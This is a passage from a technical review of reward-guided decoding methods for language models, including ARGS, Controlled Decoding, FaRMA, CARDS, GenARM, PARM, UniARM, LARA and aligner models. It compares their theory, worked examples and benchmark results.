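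The theorem is about what training guarantees. A real reward model scores partial and complete answers with the same weights, and it might generalise sensibly to partial ones even though training doesn't guarantee that it will. ARGS beat greedy decoding in the GPT-4 comparison, so its partial scores can't have been pure noise. On English-to-German translation, however, Rashid and colleagues measured a lower average BLEU score, which reflects overlap with a reference translation, with ARGS than with no guidance (29.4 against 31.7). The margins of error were larger than the gap.

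### Training on prefixes

To fix this, they propose training the reward model on partial answers, like those it will have to score. They cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length, label the prefix of the preferred answer as preferred, and apply the usual loss to the two prefixes. They repeat this for a sample of lengths.

Giving each prefix the label of its full answer is a strong assumption. An answer may begin well and lose because of an error in its last sentence, which lowers the score of its good beginning. Rashid and colleagues accept that people would struggle to compare fragments directly, and they give the label a weaker meaning. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores corresponds to the probability, in the dataset, that an answer starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second.

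Even with perfect prefix scores, the procedure doesn't reproduce the tilted distribution over complete answers. For each length i, the scores of prefixes of that length define a tilted distribution of their own:

Tᵢ(y₁ … yᵢ) ∝ p(y₁ … yᵢ) · exp( r(y₁ … yᵢ)/β )

Rashid and colleagues prove that the program draws token i with probability proportional to Tᵢ(y₁ … yᵢ) / Tᵢ₋₁(y₁ … yᵢ₋₁). The numerator comes from the best distribution for writing i tokens and the denominator from the best distribution for writing i − 1, whereas in an ordinary conditional probability both would come from the same distribution. They regard this as a drawback they must accept to get a rule that a computer can run in practice.

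A separate reward model for complete answers graded the results. The table gives average rewards over 100 prompts, with standard errors of 0.1 to 0.2.

| Task and base model | ARGS | Prefix training | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| General requests, Zephyr-7B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

Prefix training clearly helps on summaries, where it won 73% of GPT-4 comparisons against ARGS. On dialogue, the difference is within the margin of error, and prefix training won 49% of GPT-4 comparisons, tied 11% and lost 40%. Best-of-N with only ten samples did far better than either method on both tasks that used 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-4 comparisons also favored it.

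Best-of-N adds more computation than token-level guidance, at nine times what the base model uses for the original answer. Guidance adds 0.47 times that amount when the reward model is about one-twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter base model, but 4.3 times when the two are closer in size, as in the summary task. A developer with a large base model and a small reward model might therefore still choose guidance.

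### The exact score of a partial answer

There is a right answer to the question of how to score a prefix, at least if the goal is the tilted distribution T. To find the probability that T gives to a next token, add up T over all complete answers that begin with the text so far plus that token. The base model's probability for the token comes out as a factor, and what remains is an average over the ways in which the base model might continue:

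V(partial answer) = β · log( average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations )

Drawing each token with probability proportional to p(token) · exp(V/β) then reproduces T exactly. This is the ARGS rule with V in place of the reward model's score. V is a value function, an estimate of what a partial answer will be worth once finished. Each method below approximates V or replaces it with something simpler.

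Controlled Decoding (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) scores a partial answer by the plain average reward of its continuations. According to *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the base model completes many partial answers, a reward model scores the complete results, and a second model, the value function, learns to predict those scores from the partial answers alone. Training needs no preference labels beyond those used to train the reward model. But the value function is specific to the base model that wrote the continuations, so a new base model needs a new value function.

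Transfer Q*, from Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), skips the prediction. It completes each candidate with a model already trained on preferences, then scores the finished text with the reward model, so the objection of Rashid and colleagues no longer applies. If done literally, with ten candidates per position, one completion each and answers of 128 tokens, this requires generating about 81,000 tokens to produce 128.

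FaRMA, the method that Rashid, Wu and colleagues propose in the same 2025 paper, scores a partial answer by the reward of its best possible continuation. Nobody can search all continuations, so the method requires the score of each prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. If this holds at every length, each prefix's score equals the reward of the best complete answer that begins with it. Training alternates between the usual loss on complete preference pairs and a squared penalty for violating this requirement.

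The condition requires a maximum over the whole vocabulary, which would take an ordinary reward model about 128,000 runs per position. FaRMA's reward model is structured like a language model, so it scores every possible next token in one pass. GenARM, covered in the next section, uses the same one-pass design but is trained differently.

The FaRMA paper supports its choice with counterexamples to the alternatives, including prefix training. Suppose a dataset contains one excellent answer and two poor ones that all begin "It depends", and a mediocre answer that begins "Buy". The excellent answer beat the mediocre one, which beat both poor ones. "It depends" has won only one of three comparisons, so prefix training scores it below "Buy", even though only "It depends" leads to the excellent answer.

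One objection to Controlled Decoding is that average scores can favor a token that doesn't lead to the best answer. Suppose that after token A the base model is equally likely to write an answer worth 6 or one worth −6, and that after token B it always writes an answer worth 4. The best answer starts with A, but the average is 0 after A and 4 after B. The comparison becomes more complicated when the exact score is included.

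| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average continuation (Controlled Decoding) | 0 | 4 |
| Exact, β = 5 | 2.97 | 4 |
| Exact, β = 1 | 5.31 | 4 |
| Exact, β = 0.5 | 5.65 | 4 |
| Best continuation (FaRMA) | 6 | 4 |

The exact score approaches the average when β is large and the maximum when β is small. Controlled Decoding is therefore roughly right when steering is weak, and FaRMA is roughly right when steering is strong. The counterexample counts against Controlled Decoding only when β is below about 3.

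In the 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues also argue on principle that a value function should not depend on the base model, since that is the model they want to improve. The formula for V contradicts this. As long as the goal includes staying close to the base model, the value depends on how likely the base model is to produce the good continuation. Suppose that in the example, the answer worth 6 requires a next token with a base probability of one in a million, and the base model otherwise writes the answer worth −6. FaRMA's ideal score for A is still 6. If the base model is equally likely to write A or B, a program that samples with these scores at β = 1 chooses A 88% of the time and then usually misses the rare token, so about three answers in four are worth −6. With the exact score for A, which is −5.85, the program would almost never choose A. Taking the maximum over a whole vocabulary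 of imperfect estimates also tends to select an overestimate, an effect known as the winner's curse.

FaRMA nevertheless did well in the paper's own tests. The table shows results for 100 summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as both the base model and the starting point for the reward model. A separate reward model scored the summaries, with standard errors between 0.14 and 0.19.

| Method | Average reward | Reward-model calls per summary | Total minutes |
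|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.98 | 0 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 603 | 29 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 597 | 32 |
| Prefix training | 1.56 | 584 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 53 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | 2.05 | 0 | 2 |

FaRMA matched fine-tuning on reward but took two and a half times as long to run. On 50 dialogue prompts, it scored 1.80 against 1.63 for prefix training, a difference within the margin of error, and was again about six times faster. Using a reward model half the size of the base model cut the time further but lost most of the improvement.

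Controlled Decoding scored below ARGS in all five comparisons across the two papers by Rashid and colleagues, sometimes by very little. The theory would suggest the opposite, since only Controlled Decoding has a sound training target for partial answers. Perhaps the ordinary reward model generalises to prefixes better than the theorem suggests, or perhaps the value function was hard to learn from the available rollouts. The developers of a rival method also ran these tests.

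### Can an ordinary reward model score a complete segment?

A response to the theorem that needs fewer resources is to keep the ordinary reward model and choose more carefully when to use it. Half a sentence may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, but a text that stops at the end of a thought resembles a short complete answer. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARDS, a method based on this idea.

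CARDS uses the base model's uncertainty to find the segment boundaries. The next token is usually easy to predict in the middle of a phrase, but many tokens are possible at the start of a new one. CARDS measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and ends the segment when the entropy passes a threshold. An answer typically has five to ten segments.

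The base model drafts a segment, and the reward model scores the whole text up to its end. The program accepts the segment with probability

min( 1, exp( (reward − threshold)/β ) )

and otherwise drafts another. The threshold starts halfway between the prompt's own score and a target for the finished answer, then rises steadily to that target, because longer texts tend to get higher scores.

With LLaMA-7B and answers of up to 128 tokens, CARDS needed 833 runs of the base model and 39 of the reward model per answer. Best-of-N with 20 samples needed 2,560 and 20, and took three times as long. In the same comparison, ARGS with k = 40 needed 5,120 runs of the reward model, which made it as slow as best-of-N. But Khanov and colleagues had found that k = 10 works about as well, and it would need a quarter as many runs.

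Li and colleagues report that the reward model distinguishes preferred from rejected answers almost as accurately on complete segments as on full answers, and that segment scores correlate strongly with final scores. They conclude that an ordinary reward model can serve as a value function at these points. The entropy rule may not be essential. GPT-4 gave slightly higher ratings when each segment ended at a full stop instead (7.80 against 7.66 out of 10), although this required about 55% more runs of the base model.

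Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, tested the claim on somewhat longer answers, sampling up to 192 tokens per answer to a single prompt. Using the reward model and entropy threshold from CARDS, they compared the score of the first third of each answer with its final score and found barely any correlation. Cutting answers at the end of a complete segment improved the correlation only slightly.

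Both findings may be correct. Qiu and colleagues tested only one prompt, which is thin evidence, and only early prefixes, while Li and colleagues found that the relationship strengthens as the prefix approaches full length. The studies may also have measured different correlations. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the answer, so partial and final scores will correlate across a pool of prompts even when the partial score is useless for choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Only the correlation within a prompt matters for steering, and Qiu and colleagues measured that one.

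A weak correlation between partial and final scores helps only a little. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, keeping the highest-scoring of ten beginnings raises the expected final score by 1.54ρ standard deviations. That is 0.77 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.15 at ρ = 0.1.

The same paper's proposed method, TreeBoN, provides better evidence. With its usual settings, it writes 128 beginnings, each a quarter of the maximum length. It keeps the best 32, writes four continuations of each, and repeats this until the answers are finished. An ordinary reward model then picks the winner. This generates as many tokens as best-of-N with 128 samples. When Qiu and colleagues also used the ordinary reward model to choose which beginnings to keep, GPT-4 preferred the result to best-of-N, which does no pruning, only 51% to 53% of the time, with a standard error of about three points.

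TreeBoN therefore takes its partial scores from elsewhere. It follows from the definition of V that

β · log( T(token | text so far) / p(token | text so far) ) = V(text with the token) − V(text so far)

Summing this over the tokens of a partial answer gives V(partial answer) − V(prompt), and V(prompt) is the same for every candidate. So anyone with the base model and a version fine-tuned on preferences can estimate the value of a prefix from the ratio of their probabilities, insofar as the fine-tuned version approximates T. TreeBoN uses a model trained by direct preference optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues' method for fine-tuning on preference pairs without a separate reward model. TreeBoN also gives early tokens more weight, but this weighting is not part of the formula and made no clear difference.

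With this score, TreeBoN beat best-of-N in 61% to 64% of comparisons on four datasets when answers were limited to 192 tokens. The advantage shrank as the limit rose, and at 768 tokens the win rates were 47% to 52%. With a different fine-tuned model, they were 55% to 58%. In a test where each method used about the same number of tokens, TreeBoN won 63% of its comparisons with best-of-N at 192 tokens and CARDS won 51%, although Qiu and colleagues ran CARDS with settings chosen for an older model.

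The need for a fine-tuned model removes much of the reason for steering, because anyone who has one could use it to write the answers. TreeBoN beat plain beam search with the fine-tuned model 55% to 58% of the time, but beam search looks for likely text without using a reward model, so it isn't the strongest alternative.

CARDS also shows why the choice of grader matters. With Mistral-7B, it raised the average score from the reward model used for steering from 5.05 to 12.49, while the score from a second reward model, not used for steering, rose only from 6.05 to 6.14. ARGS raised the first score to 8.85, but the second fell to 2.05, well below the unsteered model's score. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to slight differences in the preferences captured by the reward models. Both methods raised GPT-4's average rating by about half a point out of ten, and with LLaMA-7B the independent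 reward model's score also rose clearly. But most of the increase with Mistral-7B was specific to the reward model used for steering.

### Intervening at fewer points

ARGS calls the reward model for every token, although many tokens hardly affect the quality of the answer. CARDS intervenes only a few times per answer. GGRO (2026) also intervenes sparsely, but it uses gradients of the reward to insert a few guiding tokens into the text. This requires access to the reward model's internals, whereas ARGS and CARDS need only its scores.

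A method can also keep the number of interventions fixed but use more samples for some than for others. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) divide the answer into blocks of equal length, sample several versions of each block and keep the one with the highest score before starting the next. They prefer to sample more versions of the earlier blocks. With twelve samples for four blocks, for instance, they might use six, three, two and one instead of three each.

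The argument for this is that the opening often determines the rest. When someone asks for help with hacking, a reply that begins with a refusal or a set of instructions will largely continue that way. On 50 prompts, reward variance across sampled blocks dropped by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by over 75% from the first to the fourth. Some of this drop is probably automatic, because the candidates for a later block share all the earlier text and the reward model scores the whole text.

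The researchers compared the front-loaded schedule with best-of-N at the budget of 30 full samples, using eight models and GPT-4.1 as the judge. On HH-RLHF, front-loading had a higher win rate against unsteered answers than best-of-N did for every model, by 1 to 12 percentage points. In a version that keeps several beginnings at once, front-loading beat an even schedule, and an even schedule beat back-loading, on all four models tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rates were 82%, 78% and 75%, respectively.

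Results on grade-school mathematics varied more. Mistral-7B rose from 54% with best-of-N to 77%, while Pythia-6.9B fell from 22% to 19%. The evaluator was a process reward model, which learns to score unfinished work from judgments of the individual steps in a solution. The theorem about arbitrary partial scores therefore doesn't apply to it in the same way. Quamar and colleagues describe all their evaluators as process reward models, but for the harmlessness tasks they used a general-purpose reward model trained on human preferences.

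They also found that the correlation between that reward model's partial and final scores rises steadily from the first block to the last. Front-loading therefore draws the most samples where the reward model is least reliable. It can still help, because the benefit of choosing among candidates depends on both how much they differ and how accurately the reward model ranks them, and openings differ most. The same samples would help considerably more if the reward model could judge openings as well as it judges endings.

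## Reward models trained to score the next token

FaRMA's reward model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, but its training needs an extra penalty to keep the scores of partial answers consistent. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, get consistent partial scores from the mathematical form of the reward instead. Their evaluator, called an autoregressive reward model, has the architecture of an ordinary language model. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability g, and the reward of an answer is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

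r(x, y) = log g(y₁ | x) + log g(y₂ | x, y₁) + … = log g(y | x)

Training needs only ordinary preference pairs. The loss is the usual one, with log g times a constant β_r in place of the score:

loss = −log σ( β_r · log g(chosen answer) − β_r · log g(rejected answer) )

Training the next-token reward model took 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for an ordinary reward model that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. After training on harmlessness preferences, the next-token reward model gave high rewards to tokens such as "respect" and "kind" and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel".

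To write an answer, the program runs the base model and the evaluator once each per position and draws the next token with probability proportional to

p(token) · g(token)^(1/β)

This β applies to log g, but training fits β_r · log g to people's preferences, so the β of the tilted distribution corresponds to the product β_r · β. In the main experiment, β was 1 and β_r was 0.05. The product was therefore 0.05, which steers much more strongly than a β of 1 would in the tilted distribution.

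### What the form guarantees

Writing the reward as a log probability looks like a restriction, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. But any reward r can take this form. Define

g(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, z))

with the sum running over all possible answers z. Then log g(y | x) equals r(x, y) minus a number that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting such a number changes neither the training loss nor the tilted distribution, so nothing is lost. Xu and colleagues also prove that each reward has only one such form, up to these constants.

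Because of that uniqueness, Rashid and colleagues' objection that the usual loss leaves partial scores arbitrary doesn't apply here. The probability of a beginning must equal the total probability of all complete answers that start with it, so the scores of complete answers determine the scores of partial ones. In the earlier example of two opening tokens worth 0 and 2, an ordinary reward model could score both tokens the same and add the whole difference at the last token, but an autoregressive one can't, because its probabilities for the last token add up to one after either beginning. If both beginnings have equally many continuations, g gives the better token 88%, and at β = 1 the program picks it 88% of the time, as the tilted distribution requires.

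The match is not exact in general. Suppose the base model is equally likely to start with A or B. After A, it writes an ending with reward 2 with probability 1%, and otherwise an ending with reward 0. After B, it has two possible endings, both with reward 1. With β and β_r both 1, a perfect evaluator gives A a probability of 61%, because it sums over the possible endings without weighting them by how often the base model writes them. The program then starts with A 61% of the time and usually gets the ending with reward 0. Its average reward is 0.48, below the base model's 0.51. The tilted distribution would choose A only 28% of the time and average 0.76.

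The example is contrived, because a real evaluator starts out as a trained language model, which gives implausible endings little weight. But the proof of generality covers only the scores of complete answers, and sampling token by token from p · g^(1/β) is still an approximation.

### DPO, proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning

GenARM's loss is close to that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the fine-tuning method behind TreeBoN's partial scores. Solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward gives r = β · log(T/p) plus a constant for the prompt. DPO puts this into the usual loss, with the model being trained, q, in place of T:

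loss = −log σ( β · log( q(chosen)/p(chosen) ) − β · log( q(rejected)/p(rejected) ) )

GenARM's loss is this formula without p. DPO produces a finished model, tied to the base model p that its developers chose before training. GenARM's evaluator is trained without reference to any base model, so a program can pair it with several base models.

An older way to transfer the effect of fine-tuning keeps p but uses a small model's version of it. In proxy-tuning, introduced by Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, a program runs the large base model, a small fine-tuned model and the same small model before fine-tuning. It adds the difference between the two small models' logits to the large model's logits, so that the next token has probability proportional to

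p(token) · q_small(token) / p_small(token)

The ratio reflects only what fine-tuning changed. Emulated fine-tuning (Mitchell and colleagues, 2024, cited by Xu and colleagues) also corrects a large model with the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version. The small models usually must share the large model's vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens. When steered with a tuned and an untuned 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Llama-3.1-8B consistently did better than either the unsteered Llama model or the tuned OLMo 2 model.

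GenARM leaves out the denominator, which saves running a second small model but means that even an untrained evaluator can change the output. If the evaluator starts as a copy of the base model, then g = p before training, and at β = 1 the program samples in proportion to p², so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. An untrained pair in proxy-tuning changes nothing, because the ratio is 1. Some of GenARM's improvement could therefore come from favouring likely tokens more strongly rather than from learned preferences. A test with an untrained evaluator would separate the two effects.

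### GenARM against other methods

Xu and colleagues used the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as the ARGS experiments. For 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 compared the answers from four steering methods with those from a model fine-tuned by DPO. In the table, a tie counts as half a win. The times are for 128 tokens on one GPU, with a base model and an evaluator of 7 billion parameters each.

| Method | Score against DPO | Seconds |
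|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.9% | 7.74 |
| Transfer Q* | 33.7% | 130.53 |
| CARDS | 41.9% | 87.09 |
| GenARM | 51.4% | 7.28 |

In direct comparisons, GenARM scored 69.4% against ARGS, 69.2% against Transfer Q* and 57.3% against CARDS. The paper's error margins are all below 0.6 points, but they can't include the variation between prompts, which alone gives a standard error of nearly three points with 300 prompts. GenARM and DPO are therefore indistinguishable here, and the lead over CARDS is fairly small. The lead over ARGS is far too large to be due to chance. Because the two methods use equally large evaluators and take about the same time, that lead is good evidence for training on the next token.

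Transfer Q* was not fully tested. To save time, the program extended each candidate by only 20 tokens instead of completing it, so the reward model was still scoring partial answers. CARDS is slow here because it drafts and rejects many segments, while ARGS and GenARM run the base model only once per token.

### A small evaluator and a large base model

The financial case for these methods is strongest when the evaluator is much smaller than the model it steers. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter evaluator on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled preference pairs, and used it to steer Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These models had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and their developers had also released a DPO version of each.

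GenARM was tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. With the smallest Tulu 2 model as the reference, GenARM did better than DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly as well at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered over 70% of the difference between the unsteered model and its DPO version. With GPT-4 as the reference, it recovered about 50% by raw win rate and over 60% by length-adjusted win rate.

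The comparison with best-of-N also depends on which model the answers are compared against. Best-of-16 with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model lost to GenARM in direct comparisons at every size, but it had a higher length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 than GenARM or even the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its short answers, which they think the adjustment favours. GenARM needs one answer from the large model instead of sixteen, so it would be attractive even at equal quality.

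With proxy-tuning, Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 base models, which had not been fine-tuned, using the difference between the predictions of the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions. Averaged over five measures of knowledge, reasoning and safety, this closed 91% of the gap between the base model and the official chat model at 13 billion parameters, and 88% at 70 billion.

Those averages overstate the large model's contribution. An untuned model barely follows instructions, so almost any chat model closes most of the gap. By the same measure, the 7-billion-parameter chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap at 70 billion parameters, and adding the large model closes only about 12 points more. Results also vary widely by task. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 9.6% for the 70-billion-parameter base model, 23.0% for the small chat model, 32.0% for the combination and 51.8%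 for the large chat model. On a test of common misconceptions, the combination gave true answers 92.3% of the time and the large chat model 85.8%, perhaps because tuning the large model's weights damaged some of its knowledge.

Proxy-tuning was weaker still on programming. A 7-billion-parameter code model solved 68.9% of the problems in one benchmark when allowed ten attempts at each. Steering the 13-billion-parameter base model with it gave 65.7%, and steering the 70-billion-parameter one gave 70.7%. A large model trained on code solved 89.2%. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a small model has specialised. A small evaluator seems to pass on style and caution more easily than skill.

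### A limit on strong guidance, and LLMdoctor

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMdoctor* that increasing the weight on a small evaluator eventually makes the large base model almost irrelevant. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, while the evaluator gives them 40% and 60%. Lowering β gives the evaluator more weight. At β = 1, the first token has a probability of 86%, and at β = 0.1, it has 14%. As β approaches zero, the program always picks the token the evaluator rates highest, and the base model only breaks ties.

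They present this as a ceiling on GenARM's performance, but the proof covers only the limit. At ordinary strengths, the combination can do better than the small model alone, as proxy-tuning's mathematics scores show. LLMdoctor also combines its two models by multiplying powers of their probabilities, so the same limit applies to it, however its evaluator was trained.

Their other objection is about credit. GenARM's training compares only the totals for two answers, and with limited data the model may assign high rewards to neutral words such as "and" to reach the right total. LLMdoctor instead obtains a reward for each token from the base model itself:

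1. It prompts the base model in two ways, once to be helpful and accurate and once to leave out important information.
2. For each token of the answers in the preference data, it measures how far the log-probabilities under the two prompts differ.
3. It scales the differences to lie between 0 and 1 and sets the small ones to zero.
4. It makes the rewards positive in preferred answers and negative in rejected ones.

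A smaller model then learns from these rewards. Its training objective assigns a value F to every beginning of an answer and requires the probability of extending one beginning into a longer one to equal the ratio of their values. An answer of 128 tokens provides 8,256 such conditions, whereas GenARM has one comparison per pair of answers. But the conditions all derive from the same label and the same two prompts, so they contain much less information than 8,256 independent conditions would. The rewards are also flawed because step 2 ignores the direction of the difference, so a token typical of unhelpful answers earns a positive reward if it appears in a preferred answer.

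On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties counted as half a win, LLMdoctor scored 61.0% against DPO and 62.1% against GenARM. GenARM scored 52.3% against DPO in the same tests, close to its original result. Removing the conditions on F lowered LLMdoctor's score against DPO to 53.2% and its diversity score from 0.47 to 0.34. Much of the gain therefore comes from the training objective. When a 7-billion-parameter evaluator steered the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, LLMdoctor's length-adjusted win rate was 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for DPO. With 805 prompts, that difference amounts to a tie, but matching full preference training of a model ten times the evaluator's size is a better result than GenARM's.

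### Mixing two preferences

Since GenARM multiplies probabilities, it can use several evaluators at once. The program raises each evaluator's probability to the power of its weight α divided by β:

p(token) · g₁(token)^(α₁/β) · g₂(token)^(α₂/β)

Suppose someone makes a risky request and the next token can be "Sure", "Well" or "Sorry". The base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A helpfulness evaluator gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a harmlessness evaluator gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With all the weight on helpfulness and β = 1, multiplying the base model's probabilities by the helpfulness evaluator's values gives 0.30, 0.09 and 0.02. Dividing these by their total of 0.41 gives the first row of results.

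| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | "Sure" | "Well" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| (0, 1) | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

At equal weights, the evaluators' effects on "Sure" and "Sorry" cancel out, and the result is close to the base model's distribution, with a small shift toward the compromise. Because the probabilities are multiplied, any one evaluator can also sharply lower a token's probability by scoring it near zero. If the harmlessness evaluator gave "Sure" a probability of 0.001 and moved the difference to "Sorry", the probability of "Sure" at equal weights would fall from 47% to 8%.

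Xu and colleagues tested such mixtures on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with GPT-4 judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately on 500 prompts. GenARM achieved better trade-offs between the two than averaging the parameters of two separately fine-tuned models, and about the same trade-offs as repeating reinforcement learning for each mixture. But the mixture weights had no common scale. The researchers trained the helpfulness evaluator with β_r = 0.5 and the harmlessness evaluator with β_r = 0.01, and they raised the harmlessness weight from 0 to 5 while lowering the helpfulness weight from 1 to 0. Setting the two weights equal may therefore give the evaluators quite different amounts of influence.

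### One evaluator for every mixture

Separate evaluators also make each additional preference more expensive, and nothing in their training prepares them to work together. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, train one evaluator that takes the preference weights as an input. They build on low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a large weight matrix θ₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM puts a small square matrix W between them:

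θ(α) = θ₀ + s · B · W(α) · A

where s is a fixed scale. One block of W is the same for all mixtures, and a linear layer computes the other block from the weights α. At each training step, the program draws random weights, builds the corresponding evaluator, and computes the usual loss separately on the pairs for each preference. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the weighted sum of these losses. One training run thus covers the whole range of mixtures.

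Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM can still fail to separate what the preferences share from what distinguishes them. Their evaluator computes one set of internal features h for all preferences and then adjusts it to (1 + γ) · h + η. It calculates the scale γ and the shift η from a weighted average of the embeddings (numerical representations) of short descriptions of each preference. They add a second training loss based on which answer wins overall under the chosen weights.

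Both papers measure results by hypervolume and mean inner product. Each mixture of weights produces an average score on every preference, and these scores form a point in a space with one axis per preference. Hypervolume is the size of the region that these points dominate, so it grows when the trade-offs improve. The mean inner product is the weighted sum of the scores, averaged over mixtures, and is higher when the output does well on the preferences with the most weight. The table gives hypervolume and then mean inner product, all from the UniARM experiments with 7-billion-parameter evaluators.

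| Base model | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, two preferences | 97.7 / 1.78 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 129.2 / 3.58 |
| Alpaca-65B, two preferences | 111.7 / 1.99 | 120.9 / 3.52 | 131.8 / 3.76 |
| Tulu-2-13B, three preferences | 97.4 / 1.07 | 119.2 / 1.21 | 125.6 / 1.34 |

The order is the same in every row, although UniARM's lead shrinks on the larger models. On Alpaca-7B, over a quarter of its lead over PARM comes from the additional loss rather than the new architecture. Without that loss, UniARM's hypervolume was 123.5.

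Percentage improvements in the mean inner product are unreliable because reward scores have no natural zero. Lin and colleagues report a 224% improvement over GenARM on Alpaca-7B, from 0.80 to 2.59. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with shorter answers, the improvement was 54%. Reward models produced all these scores, and reward models also labelled UniARM's training pairs. The results therefore measure agreement with those models, and only indirectly measure agreement with people.

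Using one evaluator for all preferences does not cut generation time in proportion to the number of preferences, because the base model still has to run. Lin and colleagues describe PARM as k times faster than GenARM for k preferences, but in their test with three preferences and 1.1-billion-parameter evaluators steering Llama-2-7B-Chat, generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM and 48 with GenARM. The saving is larger when the evaluators are larger. With 7-billion-parameter evaluators steering the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to generate 128 tokens using three evaluators, while PARM and UniARM each took 8.7.

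### Choosing the weight

In all these methods, the user or developer chooses the weights. LARA, proposed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead calculates a weight λ from a safety limit. It needs a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harmfulness, and it steers with the score r − λc. The developer sets the highest acceptable average cost, and LARA searches for the smallest λ that keeps the average cost within that limit.

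The search is easy because the average cost under the tilted distribution never increases as λ rises. LARA estimates this cost from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each, reweighting the answers for each λ it tries, and finds the right value by repeatedly halving the interval. To allow for sampling error, it repeats the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data and takes a value near the top of the range. This takes about two minutes. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20, where lower costs mean less harmful answers.

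| Cost limit | λ | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit not achievable |

The last improvements in safety require a very large penalty, and beyond a certain point the base model has no answers that are harmless enough. The limit applies only to average harm, so an occasional very harmful answer is still possible.

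The calculation assumes sampling from the tilted distribution over complete answers, so for token-level methods its λ is only a reasonable guess. Those methods did poorly in LARA's tests. ARGS, prefix training and Controlled Decoding all made Llama-3.2-3B less helpful than it was unsteered, though also less harmful, as scored by separate reward and cost models. Best-of-20 gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among methods without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with a safety constraint did better still. Controlled Decoding was the strongest of the three token-level methods, which is the opposite of what Rashid and colleagues found and closer to what the theory of partial scores predicts.

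GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave best-of-20 answers similar ratings as λ varied. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores, so both ratings may have reflected general quality. An LLM judge like this is poorly suited to testing whether a method can trade off one preference against another.

### The models tested

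LARA's tests did not include GenARM, and the evidence for GenARM and its successors comes from old models. The GenARM, PARM, UniARM and LLMdoctor papers all steered models from 2023: LLaMA-7B, the Alpaca models built on LLaMA, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the Tulu 2 family built on Llama 2. LARA's base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B, date from 2024.

Except for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the models that GenARM and its successors steered were older ones that had learned to follow instructions but had received no preference training, so even a small evaluator had a lot to correct. Current models have usually had extensive preference training already. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator might still adapt such a model to a particular taste or safety rule, but the gains in these papers are a poor guide to how much it would improve the model's general quality.

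## Aligner models that rewrite answers

An aligner is a separate language model that reads the prompt and a finished draft from the base model, then writes a corrected answer for the user. It needs only text, whereas token-level guidance needs the base model's next-token probabilities. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such models with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes Self-Corrector, a method slightly older than Aligner that also trains a corrector separately from the model that writes the drafts.

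### Copying first, then correcting

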